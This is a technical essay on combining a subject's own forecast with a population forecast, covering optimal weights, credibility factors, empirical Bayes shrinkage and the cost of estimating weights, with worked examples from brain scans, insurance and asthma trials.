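The invented patient's population forecast has no variance, and e0 is 0.075. With a weight of 0.5, moving toward the population forecast lowers error if its bias is below 0.47 cubic centimetres. With a weight of 0.2, the limit rises to 0.82. Her doctors don't know the bias, but they may be able to judge whether it could plausibly be that large.

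### When the errors are not independent

The guarantee of a positive weight depends on independence. Without it, Oberst and colleagues' general formula can give a negative weight.

Some overlap in the data does not cause this problem. If the population forecast is a pooled mean and the subject's observations make up a tenth of the pool, the two errors are related, but C is only a tenth of the subject mean's variance. Some movement toward the pooled mean therefore still lowers error.

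Another kind of overlap can remove the gain entirely. Suppose a patient's brain region is not changing, and each of her four scans measures it with independent error of variance 1. Her subject forecast is the average of the four scans, so its error variance is 0.25. The population forecast repeats the first scan, so its error variance is 1. The first scan's error enters the subject forecast with a weight of a quarter, so C is 0.25, the same as M_s. The best weight on the population forecast is therefore zero, because the subject forecast already makes full use of the first scan.

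Now suppose that the subject model weights the scans badly, giving the first a weight of 0.4 and each of the others 0.2. M_s rises to 0.28 and C to 0.4, and the best weight on the population forecast becomes −0.25. This negative weight offsets the extra weight the subject model gives the first scan, returning the weight on every scan to exactly 0.25. The brain study's population model is far more informative than a repeated scan, but it also starts from the first visit, so measurement errors from that visit can affect both forecasts.

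Economists say that one forecast encompasses another if the other adds no information about the outcome. *Forecast Encompassing Tests for the Expected Shortfall* (2019) describes the usual test, which regresses the outcome on both forecasts and checks whether the coefficients are consistent with one and zero. In the example with equally weighted scans, the subject forecast encompasses the population forecast.

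Chan and Pauwels (2015), in *Is it optimal to combine forecast with a simple average?*, prove that no combination can beat the best forecast if that forecast's error is independent of the amounts by which the other forecasts' errors differ from it. In the notation used here, this assumption makes C equal to the best forecast's mean squared error, so the other forecast deserves no weight. The gains above occur only when the assumption fails. It is reasonable in their simulations, where the best forecast comes from the true model and its only error is unpredictable noise. It is much less reasonable for a curve fitted to four scans, because the population forecast can help correct the error that comes from having so little data.

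### Noise in the outcome

Grimberg and colleagues measure error against the true local mean, but a forecaster's errors are usually measured against an actual outcome, such as the next scan, which contains irreducible noise. As the derivation showed, this noise doesn't change the best weight. It also doesn't change the reduction in squared error, because E[d²] contains no outcome noise. But the noise increases the total error, so the reduction is a smaller share of it.

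The percentage gain over the subject forecast is

gain / M_s = alpha* × (1 − C / M_s).

With independent estimates and no noise, C is zero and the gain equals the weight. If alpha* is 0.5 and the noise variance is four times e0, the best average still halves the part of the error that better forecasting could reduce, but it lowers the total error by only 10%. So a forecaster who compares predictions with outcomes will see a smaller percentage improvement than Grimberg and colleagues' formula gives, even if the weight is correct.

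Noise also makes the error correlation harder to interpret. In the earlier case, M_s was 4, M_p was 9 and the correlation was 0.3. Adding noise with a variance of 16 raises the mean squared errors to 20 and 25 and the correlation to 0.80. Without the noise, a correlation of 0.80 would have ruled out a gain, but the noise also raises the threshold to 0.89, and the best weight is still 0.234. That weight still lowers the mean squared error by 0.51, but this is only 2.6% of the subject forecast's error, down from 13%. A high correlation may mean only that the outcome is hard to predict, so the forecaster has to compare the correlation with the threshold for the same data.

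In *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, Elliott (2011) simulated this dilution with three forecasts, one much more accurate than the others. The best weights were 0.75 on that forecast and 0.125 on each of the others. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, a plain average had a 26% higher mean squared error than a combination with estimated weights. At a standard deviation of 3 the difference was 2%, and at 4 the plain average was slightly better. The estimated weight on the best forecast averaged about 0.75 throughout.

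Part of the reversal comes from error in estimating the weights. At a standard deviation of 4, the plain average would still have been about 3% worse than a combination using the true weights, but a modest estimation error could cancel a gain that small. A statistical test still rejected equal weights in 36% of Elliott's simulations at that noise level, so strong evidence that the best weights are unequal doesn't mean that using them will noticeably improve the forecasts.

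### Why a less accurate population forecast can still help

In the example where the subject forecast has a mean squared error of 4 and the population forecast has one of 9, giving the population forecast a weight of 0.234 lowers the error by 13%. The less accurate forecast helps because its errors have different causes. For example, an unusual fourth scan can tilt the curve fitted to a patient's record and make the subject forecast far too low. The population forecast does not use that scan, so averaging the two moves the result back toward the true value. When the population forecast is the worse of the two, its small weight limits how much error it adds.

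Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in Massachusetts, issued in November 2021, are an extreme example. Kim, Ray and Reich (2024), in *Beyond forecast leaderboards*, compared the models in an equally weighted combination, using a score that rewards accurate and suitably narrow ranges (lower is better). Four weeks ahead, three of the models scored 20.4, 38.5 and 123.4. The third was by far the least accurate of these, but it contributed more to the combination than the other two. Most models had predicted too few deaths and it had predicted too many, so its error offset part of theirs.

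That is one forecast for one state, and a model that is too high when the rest are too low may be less useful the next time. Kim and colleagues also show more generally that, for squared error, a model's expected contribution falls as its own error grows but rises if its errors tend to offset those of the other models. With two forecasts, offsetting errors make C low or negative.

Relative accuracy alone does not determine the weight, as two comparisons with prediction-market prices show. Neither involves a population forecast, but the weight is calculated the same way. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to estimate the probability of future events. On one set of questions, the system was less accurate than the market price, but a regression still gave it about a third of the weight, and the combination was more accurate than either on questions left out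 of the fitting. On another set, the system was more accurate than the market, and adding the market price made its forecasts worse.

*ForecastGym* (2026) gives a case where the less accurate forecast should get no weight. It averages the probabilities from four language models and blends them with the market price. The Brier score it uses is the squared difference between a probability and an outcome coded as 1 or 0, so the scores should lie on a parabola as the weight changes. The market alone scored 0.176, an even blend 0.189 and the models' average 0.219. A parabola through these three points gives 0.179 at a weight of 0.2 on the models, which matches the reported score.

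That parabola reaches its minimum at a weight of about −0.13. The implied value of C is about 0.18, slightly above the market's own mean squared error, so even a small move toward the models' average raises the error. In the benchmark's other set of scores, which covers more points in time, the same calculation gives a best weight of about 0.02. Because the scores are rounded to three decimal places, that weight can't be distinguished from zero.

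## How the weight depends on the subject's data and on differences between subjects

The best weight on the population forecast is larger when the subject's record is noisier or shorter, and when subjects differ less from one another. The earlier formulas treat the forecasts' mean squared errors as known, but a forecaster with a model of how subjects vary can calculate those errors and then the weight.

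### Subjects that differ only in their averages

In the simplest model, each subject has a true mean that stays the same over time. The true means vary around a population average with variance tau². Each subject's record contains T observations, each equal to the subject's true mean plus independent noise with variance sigma². The subject forecast is the average of the record. The population forecast is the population average, which we can estimate almost exactly from data on many subjects.

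Averaging T observations divides the noise variance by T, so the subject forecast misses the true mean with an expected squared error of sigma²/T. The population forecast misses it by the subject's distance from the population average, so its expected squared error is tau². That distance has nothing to do with the noise in the record, so the cross-product of these two errors is zero. The general formula for the weight then becomes

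alpha* = (sigma² / T) / (sigma² / T + tau²).

In the next table, sigma² is 4 and tau² is 1. Each mean squared error includes the noise in the next observation, which adds 4.

| Observations (T) | alpha* | Error of subject forecast | Error of population forecast | Error of combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 8.00 | 5.00 | 4.80 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.50 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 4.25 | 5.00 | 4.20 |
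| 36 | 0.10 | 4.11 | 5.00 | 4.10 |

With a single observation, combining the two forecasts reduces error by 40% compared with the subject forecast alone. The reduction is 10% with four observations and only 0.3% with 36, because by then almost all of the remaining error is irreducible noise.

If k = sigma²/tau², the formula becomes alpha* = k/(T + k). The two forecasts are equally accurate, and get equal weight, when the record has k observations. Using the population forecast therefore has the same effect as adding k observations to the record, all equal to the population average. In the table, k is 4. If tau² were 0.25, k would be 16, and the population forecast would get 80% of the weight for a record of four observations.

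A rough value of k is often good enough. Suppose a forecaster with four observations takes tau² to be 2 or 0.5 when it is really 1. The weight is then 0.33 or 0.67 instead of 0.5, and either way the combined forecast's error rises from 4.50 to 4.56.

These errors are averages over all subjects, and combining can increase the error for a subject far from the population average. At the best weight, combining lowers a subject's expected error if the squared distance between its true mean and the population average is less than 2 × tau² + sigma²/T. Any subject whose true mean is within 1.4 standard deviations of the population average therefore benefits, however long its record. If the true means follow a normal distribution, at least 84% of subjects benefit. The others would have lower expected error with their own forecasts, but they are hard to identify from a short record.

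### The credibility factor

The weight on the subject's own record is 1 − alpha*, or T/(T + k). This is the credibility factor that Buhlmann derived for insurance premiums. He considered every forecast of the form a + b × (average of the record) and did not require any weights to add up to one. The expected squared error of such a forecast, measured against the true mean, is

b² × sigma²/T + (1 − b)² × tau² + (a − (1 − b) × population average)².

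Setting a to (1 − b) × population average removes the last term and gives the population average a weight of 1 − b. Minimising what remains gives b = T/(T + k). The best unrestricted weights therefore add up to one in this model, so the restriction that Granger and Ramanathan questioned does not reduce accuracy.

The derivation uses only means and variances. It also holds when the noise variance differs between subjects, with sigma² as the average. *Credibility and Bonus-Malus* gives an example in which each insured person's yearly number of claims follows a Poisson distribution. Each person's expected number of claims per year is constant, and these expected numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population. A Poisson variable's variance equals its mean, so the average noise variance is 0.5. The variance between people is 1/12, which makes k equal to 6. Someone with three claims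 in three years averages 1 claim a year, but three years of data give that average a credibility weight of only 3/9, so the forecast is 0.67.

The same chapter describes the rule that actuaries used before Buhlmann's. They first worked out how many observations a record needed for its average to fall within, say, 5% of the true mean with 90% probability. They gave a record of that length full credibility, meaning a weight of 1. For a shorter record, they divided its length by the required length and used the square root as the weight. In the chapter's example, a small employer has 30 observations of dental costs, averaging $593, and the insurer's general rate is $700. Full credibility requires 123 observations, so the employer's record gets a weight of 0.49 and the premium is $647. With assumed figures for how employers differ, Buhlmann's formula gives the record a weight of 0.92 and a premium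 of $602.

The older rule has no term for tau², so it gives the same weight whether employers are nearly identical or very different. In this example they differ a great deal. Buhlmann's weight is optimal only if the population forecast equals the average over all groups. That average is $606 in the example, so a general rate of $700 is $94 too high and should get less weight than the formula gives it. Adding the square of this $94 difference to tau² lowers alpha* from 0.08 to 0.06.

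A forecaster who has to estimate the population average can still use the formula. If every subject has the same number of observations and the forecaster averages all of them, including the subject's own, the numerator and denominator of alpha* shrink by the same proportion, so the weight stays the same. The value of tau² matters more. *Credibility and Bonus-Malus* fits the model to three groups with four observations each, whose averages are 12, 13 and 8. The combined forecasts of 11.7, 12.5 and 8.8 correspond to an alpha of 0.26, but the variances printed beside them, 4.889 within groups and 5.778 between groups, imply an alpha of 0.17. The forecasts match a between-group variance of 3.44. Both 3.44 and 5.778 are standard estimates from the same 12 observations. The larger one corrects for having estimated the overall average, which makes a big difference with only three groups.

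### Subjects with different records and different variances

The forecast for a subject with a shorter record should move further toward the population forecast. Senn (2024) shows this in *The analysis of continuous data from n-of-1 trials using paired cycles*, for trials in which each patient switches between two treatments several times. In the simulated data on 12 asthma patients, ten patients complete three cycles of both treatments, one completes two cycles, and another completes a single cycle. Each cycle gives the difference between the treatments in how much air the patient can breathe out in one second.

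These differences have a variance of 24,893 squared millilitres within patients, but the true treatment effects have an estimated variance of only 1,376 between patents. That makes k about 18, so the personal and overall estimates would get equal weight for a patient with 18 cycles. The formula gives the overall estimate a weight of 0.86 for patients with three cycles, 0.90 for the patient with two and 0.95 for the patient with one. A patient whose three cycles average 348 millilitres, against 195 overall, gets a combined estimate of about 216.

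Some observations can also be more informative than others, as a year of accident costs is when it comes from a firm with a large payroll rather than a small one. The 1970 Buhlmann-Straub extension allows for this by replacing T with the sum of the weights on the firm's observations. If each year is weighted by payroll, for example, the sum is the firm's total payroll over the years in the record.

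Using a single tau² for everyone can mislead when some kinds of subjects vary more around the population average than others. In *Individual Shrinkage for Random Effects*, Giacomini, Lee and Sarpietro (2023) let each subject have its own noise variance and its own variance around that average. The best linear forecast keeps the same form, with the subject's own variances in place of the common ones.

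Suppose sigma²/T is 1 and the common tau² is also 1, so everyone gets an alpha of 0.5. Two people have records that average 4 units above the population average. One belongs to a group of healthy people whose true means have a variance of 0.1. The other belongs to a group of people with a disease that affects individuals very differently, and their true means have a variance of 9. The common weight puts both forecasts 2 units above the population average. Using each group's own variance instead gives the healthy person an alpha of 0.91 and a forecast 0.4 units above average, and gives the other person an alpha of 0.10 and a forecast 3.6 units above average. The forecasts differ because an average that high is probably noise in the healthy group and probably real in the other.

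Giacomini and colleagues call this problem the "tyranny of the majority". The error from using the common weight is proportional to the record's distance from the population average, so it is largest for unusual subjects. However, a subject's own variance is hard to estimate from a short record, and the formula does not solve this problem.

The amount of shrinkage can also vary with the subject's record. Empirical Bayes methods use data on all the subjects to estimate how their true values are distributed, then use that distribution to adjust each subject's estimate. Some estimate the distribution's whole shape, so they can shrink an extreme record less than a moderate one. However, they need the right distribution for the noise. Giacomini and colleagues calculate the error when a method assumes normal noise but the noise is skewed. With one observation per subject, a noise variance of 1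 and a skewness of 1, the estimate is off by 0.5 for an observation at the population average and by 1.6 for an observation of 3.

### From averages to regressions

Most forecasts use predictors, so subjects can differ in their slopes as well as their averages. In the October 2025 version of their paper, Pesaran and colleagues make the same comparison for linear regressions. Their subject forecasts come from individual regressions on T observations, and their population forecasts come from a pooled regression.

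Their first two propositions give the mean squared error of each forecast, averaged over a large number of subjects:

subject forecasts: average noise variance + h/T

population forecasts: average noise variance + Delta.

The quantity h is the cost of estimation error. It depends on the noise and on the values of the predictors at the forecast date, but not on how much subjects differ. With an intercept and one predictor,

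h = sigma² × (1 + z²),

where z is the distance between the predictor's value at the forecast date and its average in the subject's record, in standard deviations, and all subjects have the same sigma² and z². At the predictor's average, h is just sigma², as it was for a simple mean. Two standard deviations away it is five times as large, because an error in the slope has more effect there.

A patient's brain scans are a good example, because the main predictor is time and every forecast lies beyond the end of the record. Suppose she has four annual scans and her doctors fit a straight line to them. For a forecast one year after the last scan, z² is 5 and h is 6 × sigma². For a forecast two years after the last scan, h is 10.8 × sigma².

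Delta measures the error from ignoring differences between subjects. A population forecast misses the difference that using the subject's own coefficients would have made. Delta is the average square of that difference, minus the part that the common coefficients can explain. Pesaran and colleagues prove that Delta cannot be negative by treating it as the leftover variation from a regression. They regress each subject's departure from the average relationship on the predictors, using one set of coefficients for all subjects.

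Pooling gives lower average error than individual estimation when Delta is less than h/T. If the noise variance is 4, h is 8 and Delta is 0.2, the two methods are equally accurate at 40 observations per subject. With 20 observations, h/T is 0.4 and pooling has a 4.5% lower mean squared error. With 100 observations, h/T is 0.08 and pooling has a 2.9% higher mean squared error.

A longer record reduces h/T toward zero, but neither longer records nor more subjects remove Delta. With a long enough record, individual estimation is therefore more accurate than the population forecast whenever subjects differ in ways that affect the forecast. The formulas also require subjects to be largely independent. A recession that lowers house prices in every city at once would violate that condition unless the model includes the shared cause.

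### The weight in a regression

Their third proposition gives the single weight that minimises the average error of the combined forecasts. Pesaran and colleagues state it as the weight on the subject forecast. Converted to a weight on the population forecast, it is

alpha* = (h/T − psi/T) / (Delta + h/T − 2 × psi/T).

This is the general formula from the derivation, alpha* = (M_s − C)/(M_s + M_p − 2C), after the noise variance cancels. M_s exceeds the noise variance by h/T, M_p by Delta, and C by psi/T. The new quantity, psi, measures how strongly the subject model's estimation error and the population model's error from ignoring differences between subjects tend to push the two forecasts in the same direction.

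In many regressions psi is zero. Predictors are strictly exogenous if the noise in the outcome is unrelated to their past, present and future values. Outdoor temperature is strictly exogenous in a model of a household's heating bill, because an unexpectedly high bill does not change the weather. The subject's estimated coefficients are then right on average, whatever its true coefficients are, so their errors are unrelated to how unusual the subject is. The weight simplifies to

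alpha* = (h/T) / (Delta + h/T).

With h equal to sigma² and Delta equal to tau², this is the credibility formula again.

Last month's heating bill is not strictly exogenous as a predictor. The noise in one month's bill becomes part of the predictor for the next, which gives the estimated coefficients a small bias in short records. Using past outcomes as predictors also makes subjects' coefficients correlated with their predictors. If one household's bill depends more strongly on the previous month's bill, its bills vary more, and so does its predictor. Pesaran and colleagues show that this correlation is present in models with past outcomes, except in special cases.

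The correlation also affects Delta. Pesaran and colleagues calculate Delta for a model in which each value equals some fraction of the previous value plus noise with a variance of 1. The subjects' fractions are spread evenly over a range one unit wide. Delta is 0.117 when the average fraction is 0.3 and 0.328 when it is 0.4999, even though the fractions are equally spread out in both cases. At the higher average, some subjects have fractions close to 1. Their values move far from zero, so using the wrong fraction for them leads to large forecast errors.

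Persistent subjects also show why psi is often positive. In short records, least squares tends to underestimate persistence, especially for the more persistent subjects. The population coefficient is also too low for these subjects, because it reflects subjects in general. Both forecasts therefore return toward the long-run average too quickly, so they err in the same direction.

A positive psi raises C, which moves the weight toward the more accurate forecast. Suppose h/T is 0.2 and Delta is 0.6. If psi is zero, alpha* is 0.25. If psi/T is 0.1, alpha* falls to 0.17, and if psi/T reaches 0.2, the population forecast gets no weight. The forecaster has to estimate h, Delta and psi from the data, and psi is the hardest to estimate.

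### A weight for each subject and date

The third proposition gives one weight for everyone. Pesaran and colleagues also give a weight for a particular subject at a particular date. It requires strictly exogenous predictors, as well as coefficients that are uncorrelated with them. In the 2022 version of the paper, Pesaran and colleagues write out the errors for a single subject on which the weight depends. Let w be the list of predictor values at the forecast date, with a 1 for the intercept. Let Q be the matrix of average squares and cross-products of the predictors in the subject's record, and let Omega be the covariance matrix of the coefficients across subjects. Then

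V = (sigma² / T) × w′Q⁻¹w, the subject forecast's estimation variance,

H = w′ Omega w, the variance that comes from differences between subjects,

alpha* = V / (V + H).

Both V and H depend on w, so the best weight can change from one forecast date to the next even if the subject's record stays the same.

Unusual predictor values increase V, which favours the population forecast. But they also increase H if slopes differ between subjects, and that favours the subject forecast. The next table shows both effects for a subject with 16 observations, a noise variance of 4 and one predictor with a standard deviation of 1. Subjects' expected outcomes at the predictor's average have a variance of 1, and their slopes vary independently of those outcomes.

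| Predictor's distance from its average | alpha* if all slopes are the same | alpha* if slopes have variance 1 | alpha* if slopes have variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

If all slopes are the same, the subject's own slope estimate adds only error, which grows as the predictor moves away from its average. The weight on the population forecast therefore rises from 0.20 to 0.71. If slopes vary widely, the population slope is wrong for most subjects, and that error outweighs the imprecision of the subject's own estimate. So unusual predictor values favour pooling only when slopes differ little compared with the error in their estimates. In Pesaran and colleagues' simulations with 20 observations per subject, moving the predictors away from their averages helped the pooled forecasts when only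 intercepts varied and hurt them when slopes varied widely.

For the patient with four annual scans, the weight depends on how much rates of decline differ between people. Forecasting further ahead makes the forecast from her own slope less reliable, but it also gives an unusual rate of decline more time to take her away from the population's course.

### Shrinking each coefficient separately

A weighted average of two forecasts applies the same weight to the intercept and to every slope. This is wasteful when the subject's record is a good guide to some coefficients and a poor guide to others. An empirical Bayes regression combines the coefficients before making the forecast, and it can shrink each of them by a different amount. Pesaran and colleagues use a version that Hsiao, Pesaran and Tahmiscioglu published in 1999:

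combined coefficients = W × subject's coefficients + (I − W) × average coefficients,

W = (I + (sigma² / T) × Q⁻¹ × Omega⁻¹)⁻¹.

W is a matrix of weights on the subject's own coefficients, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of coefficients unchanged. The average coefficients are the plain average of all the subjects' individual estimates. W moves toward I as the subject's record grows or as subjects differ more, so the subject's own estimates count for more. W does not depend on the predictor values at the forecast date.

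In the example with one predictor, W has only two nonzero entries, which are the weights on the subject's own intercept and slope. The intercept, measured at the predictor's average, has a weight of 80% in every case. The slope has a weight of 94% if the variance of slopes is 4, and 80% if it is 1. As that variance approaches zero, so does the weight, and the combined slope approaches the population's. The next table compares the methods when the predictor is 2 standard deviations from its average. It leaves out irreducible noise and assumes that the forecaster knows the variances and the population coefficients.

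| Variance of slopes | Subject forecast | Population forecast | Best single weight | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 17.00 | 1.16 | 1.14 |

Using separate weights for the intercept and slopes makes a large difference when slopes are the same for everyone. The forecaster can keep most of the subject's estimated intercept, which is informative, and discard its estimated slopes, which differ from the shared slopes only by noise. A single weight shrinks both by the same proportion. Economists often use a simpler method, fixed effects, that gives each subject its own intercept and everyone the same slopes. It would have an error of 0.25 in the top row, but it would be a poor choice in the bottom row.

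Shrinking coefficients can also change the forecast when both models give the same one. Suppose the population forecast is 10 at the predictor's average and rises by 1 for each standard deviation. The subject's own line is flat at 12. Two standard deviations above the average, both forecasts are 12, so any weighted average is also 12. If slopes are the same for everyone, the subject's line is flat only because of noise in its short record, but its higher level is probably real. Empirical Bayes then estimates the level at 11.6 and keeps the population's slope, so its forecast is 13.6.

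The two methods coincide when the model has only one coefficient and they use the same population estimate. W is then a single number, equal to 1 − alpha*. Pesaran and colleagues give this as the only case, but there is a second, in which Omega is proportional to Q⁻¹. The coefficients that vary most between subjects are then also the hardest to estimate, in the same proportion, so W shrinks every coefficient equally and the subject-specific weight is the same at every date. The middle row of the table is an example.

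With known variances and strictly exogenous predictors, separate weights are never worse in expectation than a common weight. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate all of Omega, which contains 15 distinct variances and covariances for a model with five coefficients. The version Pesaran and colleagues use also assumes that the coefficients are uncorrelated with the predictors, which is seldom true when the predictors include past outcomes. The common weight from the third proposition allows for that correlation through psi.

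Mixed models produce the same kind of shrinkage. They are regressions in which some coefficients are shared by all subjects and others vary randomly between subjects. Their standard forecast, the best linear unbiased predictor, has the smallest expected squared error among unbiased forecasts that are linear in the data. When only the intercept varies, this predictor reproduces the credibility formula. When slopes vary too, it shrinks each subject's coefficients as empirical Bayes does, but toward a population estimate that gives more weight to subjects with more precise estimates.

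*Credibility and Bonus-Malus* applies several mixed models to seven years of disability losses in 121 occupations, using the logarithm of losses per dollar of payroll. In the simplest model, the standard deviation is 0.91 between occupations and 0.59 within them, so alpha* is about 0.06. One occupation lost an average of 0.795 cents per dollar, and shrinkage raised its forecast to 0.816. Giving more weight to years with larger payrolls lowered the forecast to 0.765. Also letting each occupation have its own trend lowered it to 0.692, so in this case which coefficients could vary between occupations affected the forecast more than the amount of shrinkage did.

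## Estimating the weight from the subject's own record

The best weight, alpha*, depends on expected errors that the forecaster doesn't know. The forecaster can estimate it by applying the least-squares formula, sum(r × d)/sum(d²), to the errors of past forecasts for the subject. With only a few past forecasts, the estimate can be far from alpha*, and the difference adds to the error of the next forecast.

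### The price of an estimated weight

At each past date, r = alpha* × d + e, where e is the error of the combined forecast at the best weight. Let v be the average square of e. Putting this into the formula gives

estimated weight = alpha* + sum(d × e) / sum(d²).

Suppose the errors e are independent from date to date, average zero whatever the gap, and have a constant variance v. With n past errors, the last term has a variance of about v/(n × E[d²]). Using the wrong weight costs E[d²] times the squared distance from alpha*, so the average price of estimating the weight is

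E[d²] × v / (n × E[d²]) = v/n.

The gap cancels out, because a small gap makes the weight both harder to estimate and less important.

A forecaster can avoid this price by fixing a weight a in advance, such as 0 or 0.5. A fixed weight has its own cost, so estimation pays only if

(a − alpha*)² × E[d²] > v/n.

In the earlier example with M_s = 4, M_p = 9 and an error correlation of 0.3, alpha* is 0.234, E[d²] is 9.4 and v is 3.49. The subject forecast's mean squared error is 0.51 above the minimum, so an estimated weight needs about 7 past errors to do better than the subject forecast alone. Equal weights give a mean squared error 0.66 above the minimum, which an estimated weight needs about 6 past errors to beat. With 7 past errors, the estimated weight has a standard deviation of 0.23, about as large as alpha*, and roughly one estimate in six would be negative.

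These counts are slightly too low, because sum(d²) also varies from sample to sample. With normally distributed errors, estimating the weight adds v/(n − 2) to the expected squared error, which raises the counts to 9 and 8. Blanc (2016), in *Bias–Variance Aware Integration of Judgmental Forecasts and Statistical Models*, derives the variance for weights calculated from sample covariances, which also require estimates of the means. The added error is then v/(n − 3), and the counts are 10 and 9.

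Irreducible noise matters much more. It leaves alpha* unchanged but increases v. Adding noise with a variance of 16 to the example raises v to 19.5, so even by the simple formula, the estimated weight needs 38 past errors to beat the subject forecast and 30 to beat equal weights. If errors persist from one date to the next, still more are needed, because each new error adds less information.

### Which past errors to use

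The subject model's residuals, its errors on the data used to fit it, make it look more accurate than it is, so they are a poor basis for estimating the weight. Suppose the subject forecast is the average of the record and the population forecast is a constant. The gap d between the forecasts is then the same at every date. The residuals r from an average add up to zero, so sum(r × d) is zero and the estimated weight is exactly 0, however good the population forecast is. The same happens whenever the subject model is a least-squares regression and the population model is linear in the same predictors. Other subject models may not give a weight of exactly 0, but their residuals still understate their forecast errors.

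Estimating the weight therefore requires errors from forecasts made in advance. The forecaster fits the subject model to the data available at an early date, forecasts the next observation, and repeats this for each later date. A short record allows few such forecasts. For the patient with four brain scans, fitting a straight line takes at least two scans, so only the third and fourth can supply forecast errors, and n is 2.

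Forecasts made in advance introduce a different bias. The early ones come from a subject model fitted to less data than the current one, so their errors exaggerate how much weight the population forecast should get. In the earlier model of subjects that differ only in their averages, suppose the noise variance is 4 and a subject's true mean is 1 unit from the population average. After 16 observations, the best weight on the population forecast is 0.20. But the 15 past forecasts used records of 1 to 15 observations, and the single weight that minimises their expected squared error is 0.47. Because this is more than twice the best weight, the combined forecast does worse than the subject forecast alone. Its expected squared error is 4.29, compared with 4.25 for the subject forecast and 4.20 at the best weight.

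Keeping only the last five errors would lower the target from 0.47 to 0.24, but with so few errors the estimate would be very imprecise. Even with all 15 errors and no bias, estimating the weight would not help here, because the best weight reduces the error by only 0.05, while v/n is about 0.28. The large gaps at early dates make the estimated weight somewhat more precise than v/n implies, but not nearly enough to change this. A forecaster who can estimate the variances separately would do better to calculate the weight for the current length of the record, as the credibility formula does.

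### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Forecasters who combine models have long known that estimated weights often perform worse than expected. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) traces the problem's name to Stock and Watson, who in 2004 described the repeated finding that "simple combination forecasts outperform sophisticated adaptive combination methods". The finding is surprising because the adaptive methods use the past record, while the simple combination, usually a plain average, ignores it.

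The added error v/n explains much of this. If the best weight is 0.5, estimating it only adds error. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) starts from this case, which Smith and Wallis analysed in 2009. They found that the effect of estimating the weights "is not large, nevertheless it explains the forecast combination puzzle". The 2023 paper argues that the puzzle extends far beyond their case.

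A small estimation error is enough only if the possible gain is also small. *Forecast combinations* credits Elliott with the missing step, a set of bounds on how much the best weights can gain over equal ones. The gain is often too small to cover the price. For two forecasts, Blanc's results show how many past errors an estimated weight needs. If the errors are normal and unbiased, with standard deviations σ_s and σ_p and correlation ρ, the estimated weight beats the plain average when

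n > 3 + (1 − ρ²) × (2 × σ_s × σ_p / (σ_p² − σ_s²))².

| Larger standard deviation divided by smaller | Errors needed, correlation 0 | Errors needed, correlation 0.3 | Errors needed, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 113 | 103 | 43 |
| 1.2 | 33 | 31 | 14 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| 2.0 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

If one forecast's typical error is 10% larger than the other's, a forecaster with monthly data and a correlation of 0.3 needs more than eight years of errors before estimating the weight helps. If the typical error is twice as large, five months are enough. Many published comparisons are between professional forecasters or similar economic models, whose accuracy differs little.

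Changes over time also favour equal weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* lists structural breaks, which are lasting changes in the process that generates the data, as a second cause of unstable weights. Blanc calculates how far the errors can change before an estimated weight loses its advantage. In the running example, suppose the forecaster knows the best weight of 0.234 exactly, and then the standard deviation of the subject forecast's error rises from 2 to 2.5. Equal weights would now be slightly more accurate than the old weight, and more data from before the change would not prevent this.

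Blanc also cites a 2016 result by Claeskens and colleagues that a combination with estimated weights can be biased even if every forecast is unbiased. This is because the weights are random and may be related to the forecasts they multiply. Fixed weights avoid this problem as well.

A weight of 0.5 is still not a safe default for combining a population forecast with a subject forecast, because their accuracy can differ enormously. In the treatment-effect example, a plain average multiplied the error by almost 13. Equal weights can also do badly with ordinary forecasts. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) compares the plain average of three forecasts with weights proportional to the inverse of each forecast's recent error. The inverse-error weights had a lower average error and cut the worst loss from 9.7% to 2.8%. They were almost always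 close to equal, except where one forecast was clearly better. Using a shorter window of recent errors added noise without helping to identify those exceptions. Like the shortcut M_s / (M_s + M_p), inverse-error weights leave out C, but they vary much less than the least-squares weight.

### Shrinking and restricting the estimate

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between equal and estimated weights. Blanc's thesis and a later paper with Thomas Setzer, *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination*, take an average of the two:

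final weight = lambda × 0.5 + (1 − lambda) × estimated weight.

Let P = v/(n − 3) be the expected squared error added by estimating the weight, and let G = (0.5 − alpha*)² × E[d²] be the expected squared error added by using equal weights. Moving the estimated weight a fraction lambda of the way toward 0.5 changes the added error from P to (1 − lambda)² × P + lambda² × G. For two forecasts, the best lambda is P/(P + G), which leaves an added error of P × G/(P + G), lower than either P or G. The arithmetic is the same as for combining two independent forecasts, with the estimated weight as the noisy one and 0.5 as the biased one.

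The next table applies this to the running example, where the subject forecast has a mean squared error of 4.00 and the plain average 4.15.

| Past errors (n) | Best lambda | Error with estimated weight | Error after moving toward 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.72 | 5.23 | 3.97 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 3.98 | 3.77 |
| 25 | 0.19 | 3.64 | 3.61 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 3.52 | 3.52 |

With five past errors, the estimated weight is much worse than either fixed alternative, but moving it most of the way to 0.5 gives a forecast slightly better than both. The table assumes that the forecaster knows the best lambda, which depends on alpha*. In practice, lambda must also be estimated from the data, which reduces the gain somewhat. Blanc and Setzer tested the method on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, and found that those forecasts probably violate the usual assumptions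 about the error distribution. When the assumptions held, for instance after they standardised the data used for estimation, their method beat both equal and estimated weights.

The same calculation works with any fixed weight in place of 0.5. For combining a population forecast with a subject forecast, a weight based on other subjects is a more natural target than 0.5.

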